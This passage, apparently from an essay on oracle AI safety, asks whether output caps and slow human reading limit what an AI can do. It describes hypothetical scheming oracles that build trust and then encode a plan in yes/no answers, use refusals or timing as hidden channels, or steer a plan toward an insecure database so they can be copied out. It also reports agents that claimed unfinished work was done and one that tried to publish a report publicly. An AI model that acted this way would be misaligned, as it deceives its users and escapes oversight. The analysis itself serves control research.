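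| 73 | A reader at 800 words per minute | 44,000 |
| 100 | Twice the highest figure in Zheng and Meister's table | 60,000 |

A sensible choice is 50 bits per second, with a check that the conclusion still holds at 100. If an oracle wrote prose with twice the usual information per character and the average reader didn't slow down, the reader would take in about 44 bits per second. People probably would slow down, as speakers do when they introduce unexpected words. Checking at 100 allows for Zheng and Meister's warning that some of their estimates may be off by a factor of two. It also covers the fastest reading speed that Education Progress reports, 800 words per minute at an optimized print size.

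Some estimates are higher. *Wanting to Be Understood* puts text at 190 raw bits per second, based on four words per second and six characters per word at eight bits each. This is the space the text would take up in a computer file, and it treats every character as unpredictable. The same paper puts conscious report in general at a few hundred bits per second, far above the other estimates. Designers who accept the higher figure can multiply every value in the table's last row by three or four.

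Reading speed limits how much information a person takes in per second, whatever the exact rate, but the total keeps growing. A person who reads an oracle's answers for an hour a day at 22 bits per second takes in about 29 million bits in a year. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. That is a tiny amount for a computer, but it is as much as a person could learn from experience in a lifetime. Slow reading therefore limits an oracle's influence much more in a ten-minute consultation than over years of use.

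Even at a low bit rate, a message can convey complex ideas. Jiang notes that a few words can call up a large structure of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry in a codebook. Someone who hears "car" pictures a box on four wheels, though the message contained none of those details. An oracle needs very few bits to remind its reader of a fear, a debt or a grudge, because the bit rate limits only what the oracle selects, not what was already in the reader's mind.

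### Adding up all the readers

More readers raise the limit. Ten officials who each read a different chapter of the report can take in ten times as much as one. *information throughput of biological humans and frontier*, a short forum post, extends this to everyone alive. It assumes a person can manage at most 50 bits per second, which gives an upper bound of about 500 gigabits per second for humanity.

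A companion calculation uses a population of 8 billion and treats the result as a limit on control:

50 × 8 billion = 400 billion bits per second

The author defines control as narrowing down the possible futures. An agent that makes one yes/no choice per second can at best halve the set of possible worlds each second, keeping whichever half it prefers. At 50 bits per second, a person could pick one option out of 2^50, or about a million billion, every second. The author connects this with "empowerment," a concept in reinforcement learning that uses channel capacity to measure how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it later.

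The total is far higher than humanity's real control, because it assumes that all 8 billion people act as a single rational agent and that their choices are completely independent. Independence matters for oracles too. If a million people spend ten minutes reading the same published answer, they all take in the same 13,000 bits, so the oracle has made no more choices than it would have made for one reader. If it writes a personalized answer for each of them, it can make up to 13 billion bits of choices.

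The author later decided that the claim about control was not quite right, after the AI researcher Nate Soares objected that a person can use a few bits to start a machine that then keeps acting on their behalf. Another reader asked whether 400 billion bits per second was even a small amount. That rate allows a choice among 2^400,000,000,000 possibilities every second, and a single person who makes one yes/no choice per second can select among more than 2^31,000,000 courses of action in a year. The reader asked which important task would need more control than that. This calculation can't settle the question because it counts possibilities without measuring how much they matter, which is also why nobody can calculate K.

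### Could an oracle write a book that transforms its reader?

If people can't absorb much, even a perfect text should change them only slowly. Participants in an online discussion tested this idea by asking whether an oracle could write a book of normal length that would let a beginner defeat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. They cared because an oracle that could do this might also write a book that made people much better at AI safety research.

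A skeptic was very confident that Carlsen would crush the beginner. The skeptic argued that learning speed depends on both the material and the learner, so once the material is perfect, only the reader limits it. The examples in chess books are already far better chosen and explained than a pile of random games, yet beginners who read these books don't become grandmasters.

A second participant thought this argument judged the best possible book by the best existing one. People have put far more effort into playing chess well than into distilling it for learners. Players already rely on concepts such as "pressure" and "development," which compress many positions into one idea. The best possible book might add a hundred more, explained so well that a reader would remember them without effort, and knowing them could make up for a weaker ability to calculate moves.

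A third participant pointed to results in machine teaching, the study of how to choose the examples that teach a learner fastest. This participant called the results dramatic and surprising but admitted that their practical value was open to question. The skeptic, who hadn't known about the results, replied that they were just what one would expect if much better teaching material were possible, and withdrew the objection.

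The skeptic may have conceded too much to machine teaching. A simple example shows why it can look so powerful. Suppose a scale has 1,000 positions, blue below some cut-off and red above it. A learner who sees random positions may need hundreds of examples to locate the cut-off exactly. A learner who chooses which positions to ask about needs about ten. A teacher who already knows the answer needs to show only two, the last blue position and the first red one. But there are 999 such pairs, so identifying the right one still takes about 10 bits. The teacher spares the learner redundant examples but doesn't increase the amount of information that gets through per second.

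Good teaching therefore makes better use of the bits a reader can take in, without raising the limit. A 100-page book with 300 words per page holds about 165,000 bits and takes about two hours to read. How much good teaching helps in chess is unknown, because nobody has measured how many bits separate a beginner from a grandmaster, or how many of them a person can learn without practice.

The participants also considered a book that would only list moves for the beginner to play, without teaching chess. If the author could predict Carlsen perfectly, half a page would be enough. Otherwise, the book would need lines of play that leave Carlsen almost no choice. The skeptic assumed that a beginner could memorize 1,000 moves and found that this was still not enough. Even if Carlsen made the expected reply 98 percent of the time, he would follow a 40-move line to the end in only about 45 percent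 of games. The skeptic also checked a real opening against records of past games and found that, after six moves, opponents had made all the expected replies only about 20 percent of the time. The second participant agreed that this approach would fail. This participant added that how much the perfect book could teach was a different question, but that teaching alone would definitely not be enough to beat Carlsen.

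The list of moves failed because Carlsen had too many possible replies, not because it took too long to read. If each move is one of about 32 options, 1,000 moves hold 5,000 bits, which the average person can read in less than four minutes. Hard-to-predict reactions from other people would create the same difficulty for an oracle using a person to carry out a long plan.

The skeptic's doubts applied only to books that help their readers. The skeptic said it would not be surprising if a carefully written book made Carlsen lose to a beginner, or left a beginner obsessed with chess at the expense of everything else. Such a book doesn't have to teach a difficult skill, so the slowness of human learning offers little protection against it.

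## The view that a few bits can be enough to steer events

Output caps and slow reading protect people only if an oracle that conveys fewer bits has less power over events. Some researchers doubt that it does, because they think the damage depends on what the answer is used to decide, however few bits it contains. Suppose a dam operator asks an oracle whether to open the floodgates tonight. The answer carries one bit and takes a fraction of a second to read, but acting on it could flood a valley.

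A theorem from control theory limits, in bits, how much control anyone can gain from information. It seems to contradict the view that a few bits can be enough to steer events, but it limits something narrower than influence. An attempt to extend the theorem to the power to choose outcomes failed.

### What information is worth to a controller

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, asked how much a controller gains by observing the system it controls. They compared it with a controller that acts without looking, such as a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. Let X be the state of the system beforehand, A the controller's action and Y the state afterwards. Success is the fall in uncertainty:

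ΔH = H(X) − H(Y)

If a room could be at any of 32 equally likely temperatures and a thermostat always brings it to 20 degrees, the entropy falls from 5 bits to 0, so ΔH is 5. The theorem states that

ΔH ≤ ΔH_max,blind + I(X; A)

The last term is the number of bits that the action gives about the starting state. It is zero for a controller that never observes the state. The other term, ΔH_max,blind, is the largest fall in entropy that a controller could achieve without observing the state, given the most favorable probabilities for the starting state.

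To prove this, sort all the cases by the action taken. Within the group where the controller chose one particular action, it did the same thing every time, just as a blind controller would have, so the entropy fell by at most ΔH_max,blind. Averaging over the groups gives

H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_max,blind

Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y|A). The fall in entropy, H(X) − H(Y), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|A) + ΔH_max,blind, where H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X; A) by definition. Each group has its own probabilities for the starting state, so the blind term has to allow for all of them.

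Touchette and Lloyd conclude that one bit of information can improve on acting blind by at most one bit. MIT News gave the example of a baseball batter who gets one more bit about the ball's path, and reported that every bit brings a corresponding reduction in uncertainty. A guessing game shows that the benefit of each bit is less regular than that.

A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who sees nothing can do no better than to enter some fixed string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32 and each of the other 30 possible strings with probability 1/32, so its entropy is

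(2/32) × log2(16) + (30/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits

A player who sees the first digit can enter 11111 if it is 1 and 01111 if it is 0. Both strings now become 00000, and the entropy falls to 4.85 bits. The table shows how this strategy continues.

| Digits seen | Probability of 00000 | Output entropy (bits) | Reduction due to the latest digit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | – |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
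| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 32/32 | 0 | 2.83 |

Here ΔH_max,blind is 1 bit, because if the computer only ever picked 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would turn one bit of uncertainty into none. By the theorem, five digits could therefore reduce the entropy by at most 6 bits, and they reduce it by 5. But the first digit reduces it by 0.09 bits and the fifth by 2.83, so raising an output cap from four bits to five can add more than one bit of control.

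### Replacing observation with advice

An oracle can supply information that a controller would otherwise get by observing the world. Let X be the state of the world, A the action a person takes on the oracle's advice, and Y the outcome. If the oracle has N permitted answers and the person knows nothing else about X, the mutual information I(X; A) is at most log2(N) bits. Limiting the number of answers would then also limit how much the person's action can reduce uncertainty about Y beyond what is possible without information about X.

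People usually know something about their situation already. If S is what the reader observes directly, the bound becomes

ΔH ≤ ΔH_max,blind + I(X; S) + log2(N)

and the output cap affects only the last term. An air traffic controller whose screen shows 500 bits about the positions of aircraft might ask an oracle which of two procedures to follow. The oracle contributes 1 bit, but the bound allows for 501. Both procedures use everything on the screen, so the oracle's single bit determines how the controller uses the other 500.

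The blind term can be large too. Suppose a machine has a million equally likely states, or about 20 bits of entropy, and a lever that restores its factory settings. Anyone can reduce the entropy to 0 by pulling the lever, without knowing anything about the machine. An oracle designed to bring about a reset would recommend the lever every time. The action would then reveal nothing about the starting state, so I(X; A) would be zero, even though the oracle's advice was the only reason anyone pulled the lever. The theorem measures how well actions fit the circumstances, but advice can be harmful without depending on them.

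The blind term is also generous, because it is based on a blind player in the easiest possible situation. In a variant of the guessing game, a wrong guess replaces the string with one of the 31 strings other than 00000, chosen at random. The player knows that the computer picked either 10101 or 01010, with equal probability. With one bit of advice, the player can make the output 00000 every time. Without it, the player guesses wrong half the time, which leaves 3.48 bits of uncertainty about the output, so one bit of advice removes 3.48 bits of uncertainty. The theorem still holds because its blind player already knows the string and has no uncertainty to remove. The advised player reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, which is exactly one bit more than that baseline, as the theorem allows. Measuring how much difference an oracle made would mean comparing its reader with the same reader in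 the same situation without the advice, and the theorem doesn't limit that difference to one bit.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. Suppose it rains on half of all days and someone wants to be suitably dressed for an errand. A one-bit weather forecast lets them go out suitably dressed every day. Staying at home every day takes no information and makes the outcome just as predictable, because the errand never gets done. Both reduce the entropy to zero. A theorem about entropy therefore doesn't distinguish an oracle that reliably guides a country to prosperity from one that reliably guides it to ruin.

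The 2019 paper *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* credits Delvenne and Sandberg's 2013 work with suggesting how to extend the theorem to more general cost functions. Simply replacing entropy with a score for how good the outcome is doesn't work, because the resulting limit is the same however much information the controller has. A controller's average improvement over many situations can't exceed the improvement from the best action in the single most favorable situation, and a blind controller that may choose its situation already achieves that.

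### Fifty bits that unlock a million

The kind of control that matters for safety is the ability to bring about whichever outcome one wants. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to measure it. A person receives a random goal, a long string of coin flips, and tries to make the outcome reflect it. The number of bits of optimization is the most an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits about the environment lets a system perform at most n more bits of optimization.

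The conjecture holds in simple cases. Suppose flipping either of two switches turns a hallway lamp on or off, and someone else has set one switch at random. A person who sets the other switch without seeing the first one or the lamp has no control, because the lamp will be on half the time whatever they do. Seeing how the first switch is set gives them one bit of information, which lets them choose whether the lamp is on and so adds one bit of optimization.

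The rule fails in other cases, such as a machine that takes 100-bit numbers as input and is randomly set to accept either only odd numbers or only even ones. It repeats the numbers it accepts and outputs zero for those it rejects. A person who knows the setting can convey 99 bits, while a person who doesn't will have half of their numbers rejected and can convey only about 50 bits on average. One bit of knowledge therefore adds about 49 bits.

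Wentworth abandoned the conjecture after finding a more extreme example. A channel can carry a message of one million bits, but a random 50-bit password guards it. The sender submits a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome, and if it is wrong, the outcome is zero. Without the password, the chance of success is 1 in 2^50, so the sender conveys an average of about one billionth of a bit:

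2^−50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000000001

With the password, the sender conveys the full million. Fifty observed bits have brought almost a million bits of optimization.

A sender's control can grow quickly as they learn more of the password. Someone who knows 30 of the 50 bits conveys about 1 bit on average, someone who knows 40 conveys about 1,000, and someone who knows 49 conveys 500,000. Each extra bit known doubles the total, and Wentworth came to expect this to be roughly the fastest possible growth. A person who can't see a random bit can guess it and be right half the time, so seeing it should do little more than double what they can achieve. This argument is informal, not a proof, and it needs a small correction for cases like the lamp, where control rises from zero to one bit.

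The example doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. The outcome is almost certainly zero without the password and certainly the sender's chosen message with it. If the sender always wants to send the same message, both outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, so a measure based on entropy shows practically no difference between them. Wentworth's measure shows a difference of a million bits because it counts how many different outcomes the sender could have brought about.

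The data-processing inequality also holds here. If an oracle reveals a 50-bit password to its reader, the oracle has made 50 bits of choices, and the other million bits come from the reader. The worry is that the oracle has given a possibly careless or malicious person the power to steer the world in fine detail, though it has not done so itself. Fifty bits is about eight random keyboard characters. Even someone who took in only 5 bits per second could read them in ten seconds, so slow reading gives no protection against such an answer.

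### Whether locks are unusual

One commenter felt the password example was cheating because it depends on a system where a tiny amount of information gives a huge amount of control. Most systems probably don't work that way, and an environment with randomly chosen rules would be unlikely to behave like a lock. Wentworth liked the idea of a limit that covers the whole world, including the person who acts. A password might then give someone great power over one part of the world without increasing their control over the whole. But Wentworth couldn't see how to get a useful result from such a limit.

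Another commenter replied that short pieces of knowledge often have enormous effects. Knowing Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, lets people build electronics. Knowing the right catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia, lets them produce large amounts of fertilizer and explosives. If chemists had narrowed the choice to 4,000 candidates, an oracle could identify that catalyst with 12 bits.

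The first commenter pointed out that these are facts about how nature works, which can be stated briefly because they apply everywhere. Running a chemical plant still takes a great deal of information about what is in each tank, and that information grows with the output. The distinction is fair but offers little reassurance about oracles, because the engineers already have instruments that measure what is in the tanks. They lacked the catalyst, which an oracle can identify in a few bits.

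How common locks are where people use oracles also matters more than how rare they are among all possible systems. People build locks on purpose. Codes for bank accounts, computer networks and weapons give a few people a great deal of control, and a committee's one-bit vote can commit a large organization. A search for new drugs or materials is similar, since researchers seek advice precisely when a short answer would let them do much more. Designers can keep an oracle away from passwords, but removing every question whose answer unlocks something would also remove much of the reason to use an oracle.

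### Starting something that keeps acting

Nate Soares's objection to the estimate of humanity's total control also applies to oracles. A program could implement a superintelligent AI whose goal is to serve whoever presses its "go" button. Pressing the button is a single yes/no choice, but the AI would then observe the world, work out what that person wants, and keep acting on it, perhaps for centuries. The estimate's author acknowledged that a finite amount of information can start an agent that takes unlimited actions on someone's behalf.

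Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. So even if the machine started without a master, a 33-bit message would be enough to tell it whom to serve. The machine could learn that person's wishes by observation, so the message would not need to describe them.

Even a one-bit answer could lead an oracle's readers to start another system or release the oracle itself. The limit of log2(N) bits assumes that the oracle stays boxed, so it would not cover anything the oracle did after its release.

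The objection doesn't show that such an answer exists in any particular case. The button in Soares's example is powerful because someone has already built the machine behind it. Where no such machine exists, an oracle would have to convey a design for one, which takes many more bits, or persuade people to build one. A short answer therefore becomes more dangerous as people build more systems that can act on their own. A "yes" that is harmless now might later start something irreversible, even if the oracle and its cap stay the same.

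### Spelling out a plan in yes/no answers

*A Proof Against Oracle AI*, a proof sketch posted to LessWrong in 2020, describes an oracle that can answer only yes or no but pursues a goal of its own. It answers truthfully until people trust it. At some point it works out a procedure that would achieve its goal. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and answers to questions such as "Is the first bit 1?" can convey any string, so the oracle only has to work the procedure into its sequence of answers. People may not notice what they are doing, because they can't see as far ahead as the oracle. If they become suspicious, it can go back to answering honestly and try again later.

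A commenter asked why anyone would put such a question to an oracle even once, let alone thousands of times. Another replied that a malicious user might, by asking for a program to help take over the world and then asking whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. A 10,000-byte program would take 80,000 questions. A person asking one question per minute for eight hours a day would need 167 days, but a script asking one per second would finish in less than a day.

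The sketch proves that yes/no answers can encode a plan, but not that people who aren't looking for one would decode it and carry it out. With a malicious user, the oracle doesn't need to deceive anybody, and limiting the number of questions would be an effective defense. With honest users, the oracle would have to find a plan whose steps coincide with their ordinary decisions. Twenty yes/no answers about which projects to fund could select one of about a million sequences of decisions, and people would carry it out without decoding anything. But the oracle could choose only among sequences its users had made available, and it would have to predict how the rest of the world would respond to each.

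Commenters also suggested fixing all the questions in advance, so that one answer can't affect which question comes next, and using several oracles that have no information about each other. These measures make a long plan harder to carry out, but an oracle could still choose its answers to a fixed set of questions for their combined effect.

A count of the bits an oracle sends also has to include signals that aren't part of the answer. An oracle can steer research by replying "undetermined", and it can also convey information by choosing which questions to leave unanswered. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* counted this as one bit per question, asked whether an oracle could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way, and answered "maybe." Sending a kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions. Timing can carry information too, so the same commenter wanted every answer delivered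 after a fixed time. If a one-bit answer can arrive in any of 60 distinguishable seconds, the delay adds almost 6 bits.

### How many bits there are in a choice of database

Participants in that discussion also disagreed over what counts as one bit. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes letting an untrusted oracle choose only from a small random selection of the acceptable answers. The commenter Gwern objected that even one bit of malicious choice could have large effects.

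In Gwern's example, people ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan uses a lot of cloud computing, including copies of the oracle that supervise parts of the work, and it needs a database. The oracle can recommend MongoDB or PostgreSQL, which are both widely used and would both work. According to Gwern, MongoDB's developers tended to leave security to users and shipped it with default passwords, a weakness PostgreSQL's developers had fixed in the 1990s. The oracle expects that the people running the plan will forget to change the password, and that outsiders will then find the database and copy the oracle out of it. It therefore recommends MongoDB every time. Reviewers see a sensible plan with a truthful list of MongoDB's advantages, and they approve it.

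Another participant replied that this bit is important, not random, and that being free to choose it would amount to far more than one bit of malicious choice under Fischer's proposal. When two acceptable plans remain, the oracle can choose between them, but it can't pick any decision it likes and change only that. Fischer agreed and remarked that measuring optimization in bits is much subtler than it first appears.

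Suppose a plan contains 128 either-or decisions and an oracle can tamper with any one of them. The participant who objected to Gwern's example is right that this takes 8 bits, not 1, because the oracle needs 7 bits to choose which decision to change and 1 bit for the change itself. Now suppose that only two plans remain, drawn at random from all the acceptable ones, half of which use MongoDB. The oracle can pick a MongoDB plan unless both use PostgreSQL, which happens a quarter of the time, so its one bit raises the probability of a leak from 50 percent to 75 percent. With four plans to choose from, or 2 bits, the probability would be 94 percent. Gwern's conclusion still holds, because an oracle needs very few bits to get a dangerous option when such options are common.

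If only one acceptable plan in a million were dangerous, an oracle choosing between two random plans would have about a 2 in a million chance of being able to pick a dangerous one. The dispute is therefore mostly about how common dangerous plans are. Fischer expects them to be extremely rare because taking over the world is difficult. Gwern thinks computer systems are normally insecure, so any plan that doesn't include a serious effort to prevent leaks is likely to cause one. In an earlier version of Gwern's story, the oracle has no hidden aim. The plan never mentions changing the default password, since that has nothing to do with curing cancer, and the model leaks anyway. No limit on bits could have prevented the leak, because the oracle didn't use any to cause it.

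Fischer answered that eliminating deliberate sabotage is still very valuable. He said ordinary security failures are easier to prevent, for example by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and not using it to carry out the plan. Gwern replied that people would once have expected language models to stay off the internet too, but developers connected them.

### What would make a bit limit a safety limit

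A limit on bits does guarantee one thing. It limits how much more likely an oracle can make an outcome than a random answer would have made it. Suppose there are N permitted answers, and each would lead to a disaster with some probability. The probability for the worst answer can't be greater than the sum of all N probabilities, and that sum is N times their average. The average is what people would face if they picked an answer at random and treated it as the oracle's. Therefore

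P(disaster if the oracle chooses) ≤ N × P(disaster if the answer is random)

Each bit can at most double the risk. If a random answer would cause a disaster one time in a billion, an oracle with 10 bits can raise that to at most about one in a million, however intelligent it is. If a random answer would cause a disaster one time in a hundred, 7 bits are enough for the limit to reach 100 percent, where it guarantees nothing. For the question about the dam, one bit is enough, because a coin flip would open the floodgates half the time.

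To turn a bit limit into a safety limit, designers therefore have to show that random answers are very safe. They can sometimes check this. People have long picked stocks from lists, for good and bad reasons, without disasters on the scale that worries AI researchers. But to show that the risk from an oracle choosing among 1,000 stocks is below one in a thousand, designers would need to know that the risk from a random pick is below one in a million. People might also invest far more money on an oracle's advice than on an ordinary tip, so past experience could understate the danger. The estimate has to include the chance that an answer unlocks a powerful system, starts one, or leads somebody to release the oracle.

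The limit also has to apply to the total bits in all answers that could contribute to the same disaster. Two 10-bit answers can multiply the risk by about a million, and a hundred can multiply it by 2^1,000. Refusals and delays count toward the total if the oracle controls them.

The same calculation is discouraging for anyone who relies on slow reading alone. A person who reads for ten minutes takes in about 13,000 bits, so the multiplier is 2^13,000, a number with more than 3,900 digits. Nobody could show that random text is safe enough to offset a multiplier that large. Ten minutes of reading may still be safe, but the number of bits gives no reason to think so. Capping the output at a few bits can provide a guarantee by this calculation, if the options are harmless enough to begin with.

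*How to safely use an optimizer* relies on a similar condition, that dangerous answers are far rarer than acceptable ones. Fischer accepts that this condition fails for very ambitious requests. If someone asked the AI running a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips, most plans that met the target would be terrible for everyone. One commenter doubted that the condition holds for any plan big enough to secure the world against dangerous AI, because most such plans eventually involve technology that could take over the world, but thought the method looked very useful for anything less ambitious.

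## The view that the limit disappears when answers are not read

One entrant in Armstrong's 2019 contest for oracle questions proposed using an oracle to recover the many bitcoin wallets whose owners have forgotten their passwords. The oracle would get a wallet's address and guess the password, a program would enter the guess without anyone reading it, and the owner would pay a share of the recovered money, which could fund AI safety research. The entrant's general rule was to use an oracle where a true answer is profitable and easy to check, and where no person sees the answer, so that a false one can't expose anyone to dangerous information.

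Another participant asked how this could be low-bandwidth, since anyone with a list of possible passwords could try them all without an oracle. The entrant replied that the oracle would not be given a list. Armstrong accepted the entry. He ruled that it went against the technical definition but was "somewhat in the spirit" of it, because people would see so little of the answer.

A random 12-character password drawn from 95 possible characters holds about 79 bits. If the oracle's answer is a wallet password that goes straight to a machine, the people running the oracle learn only whether the wallet opened, which is at most 1 bit. The oracle can't persuade, bribe or frighten anyone with an answer that nobody sees. But people's slow reading no longer restricts it either, because the machine receives all 79 bits.

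In this case the wallet itself limits the oracle, because every wrong password has the same effect. The oracle's choice among 2^79 strings can lead to only two outcomes, unless some string exploits a bug in the program that pastes it. Most programs that act on an AI's answers allow many more outcomes. A computer that runs scripts, for example, does something different for almost every script.

### Where the reader drops out of the calculation

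The limit from slow reading assumes that every effect of an answer passes through a person's understanding. If the message also goes to a machine, the oracle has another route to the world. Let R be what the reader takes in, as before, and let D be whatever a machine does with the message directly. The later state of the world, W, then depends on the oracle's choice O through R and D together, and the data-processing inequality gives

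I(O; W) ≤ I(O; R) + I(O; D|R)

The reader's term, I(O; R), is still at most r × T. The machine's term, I(O; D|R), is the information that the machine's behavior carries about the oracle's choice beyond what the reader took in. It is zero if the reader has understood everything the machine will do, and can be as large as the whole message if the reader has understood nothing.

Suppose a model writes a 400-line program and a 100-word summary, and a developer reads the summary and runs the program. The summary holds about 550 bits. At 40 characters per line, the program has 16,000 characters, so it holds about 16,000 bits even if code is as predictable as English prose. The reader limit applies only to the summary, which may not describe the program accurately. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers who use AI coding agents, and 41 percent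 said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

Machines also write much faster than people read. A model that produces 100 tokens per second puts out 370 bits per second, at the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured for short stories. That is about 17 times the 22 bits per second of an average reader. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when necessary. Four models writing continuously at this speed would produce about 67 times what the engineer could read.

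A rough, now outdated estimate put the output of all frontier language models at about 10 million tokens per second, or 37 million bits per second at 3.7 bits per token. About 1.7 million people reading around the clock could have kept up, so the world probably had enough readers at the time. People leave answers unread mainly because they would rather spend the time on something else.

### Answers that a machine carries out

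A machine can act on an answer the moment it arrives. Another entry in *Contest*, "Superintelligent Agents," showed how easily an oracle can be turned into a system that acts. The oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and the system then does it. In a rival entry, the oracle predicts a useful message that people would send to their past selves. Such a message could also recommend an action, so the entrant thought the only real difference was that the rival entry kept a person between the prediction and the action. Without that person, the system could act faster.

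An oracle can choose far more when its answers are acted on quickly. Armstrong's oracle conveys 10 bits when it picks one stock out of 1,000 and waits a year for its score. If a trading program automatically followed an oracle's instructions to buy or sell one of the same 1,000 stocks every second, it would make 23,400 trades in a trading day of six and a half hours. Each trade is a choice among 2,000 options, so the oracle would convey about 257,000 bits a day. The list of stocks would be no longer than before, but nobody could consider what each possible sequence of trades might do.

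Products that work this way are now on sale. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that their users connect. OpenAI intends them to act, so they are agents, not oracles. But the language model inside an agent only produces text, and other software acts on it. Anyone with an oracle could connect it to similar software.

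Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of how people gradually give up reading. It originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August 2026, Anthropic started making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. Another program now judges each action in this mode and blocks those that look risky, and the user never sees most actions before they happen.

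An action can also have effects that don't show up in the finished work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it. If it hadn't, an employee could have read the whole report without learning that it had been made public.

### Approval without reading

Requiring a person to approve each action does not fully restore the reader limit, because a person can approve something without reading it. If an oracle writes a plan and a committee votes on it, a one-bit "yes" puts the entire plan into effect. The reader limit then applies only to the parts that the committee understood.

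People have much more AI output to read than they used to. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals to estimate how much of the code they contributed in 2025 was generated or significantly assisted by AI, and their estimates averaged 42 percent. In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve this code.

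Anthropic's share is higher. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a short Chinese report on the company's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer in the second quarter merged only 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work. Output may have jumped between the two quarters, or the larger figure may be an average that a few very heavy users pull up.

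If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times as much would be 4,500 lines. At 40 characters per line and the average reading speed for ordinary prose, 100 lines would take about three minutes to read and 4,500 lines would take two and a quarter hours. An engineer looking for mistakes would need longer, because they have to read more slowly and reread difficult parts. So people could still read everything, but it would take up much of the working day.

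Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) says that its engineers' output had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It says customers reported that many proposed changes got "skims rather than deep reads."

Permission requests get even less attention. Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of them but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

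Anthropic tested this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in an environment set up for the study, and partway through each session Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

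The testers had enough time to read the request, since a 60-character command takes the average reader about three seconds. Most of them either didn't read it or didn't recognize the danger, so slow reading doesn't explain these results.

The experiment also suggests how little an approval is worth as evidence. Assume that people refuse 3 percent of harmless requests, which is the overall refusal rate in Claude Code, and 13.6 percent of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by

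0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous before anyone looks at it, about 1 in 11,200 is dangerous among those that people approve.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, and might have been more careful if the files had been theirs. Anthropic also published the results to support its switch to auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

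Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. Wu and colleagues cite several older findings that fit this pattern. People monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. In one experiment, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

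In their own survey, 203 developers reported in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for letting an agent read passwords or other sensitive files to 36 percent for letting it use the internet or outside services. The answers were self-reported and the sample wasn't random, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

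Comparisons between groups of developers in the survey are more informative. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

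Public records of software projects give a more mixed picture. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Of the pull requests studied, 61 percent had no recorded review, and only other AI systems had reviewed most of the rest. A person had taken part in reviewing only about 16 percent of the total.

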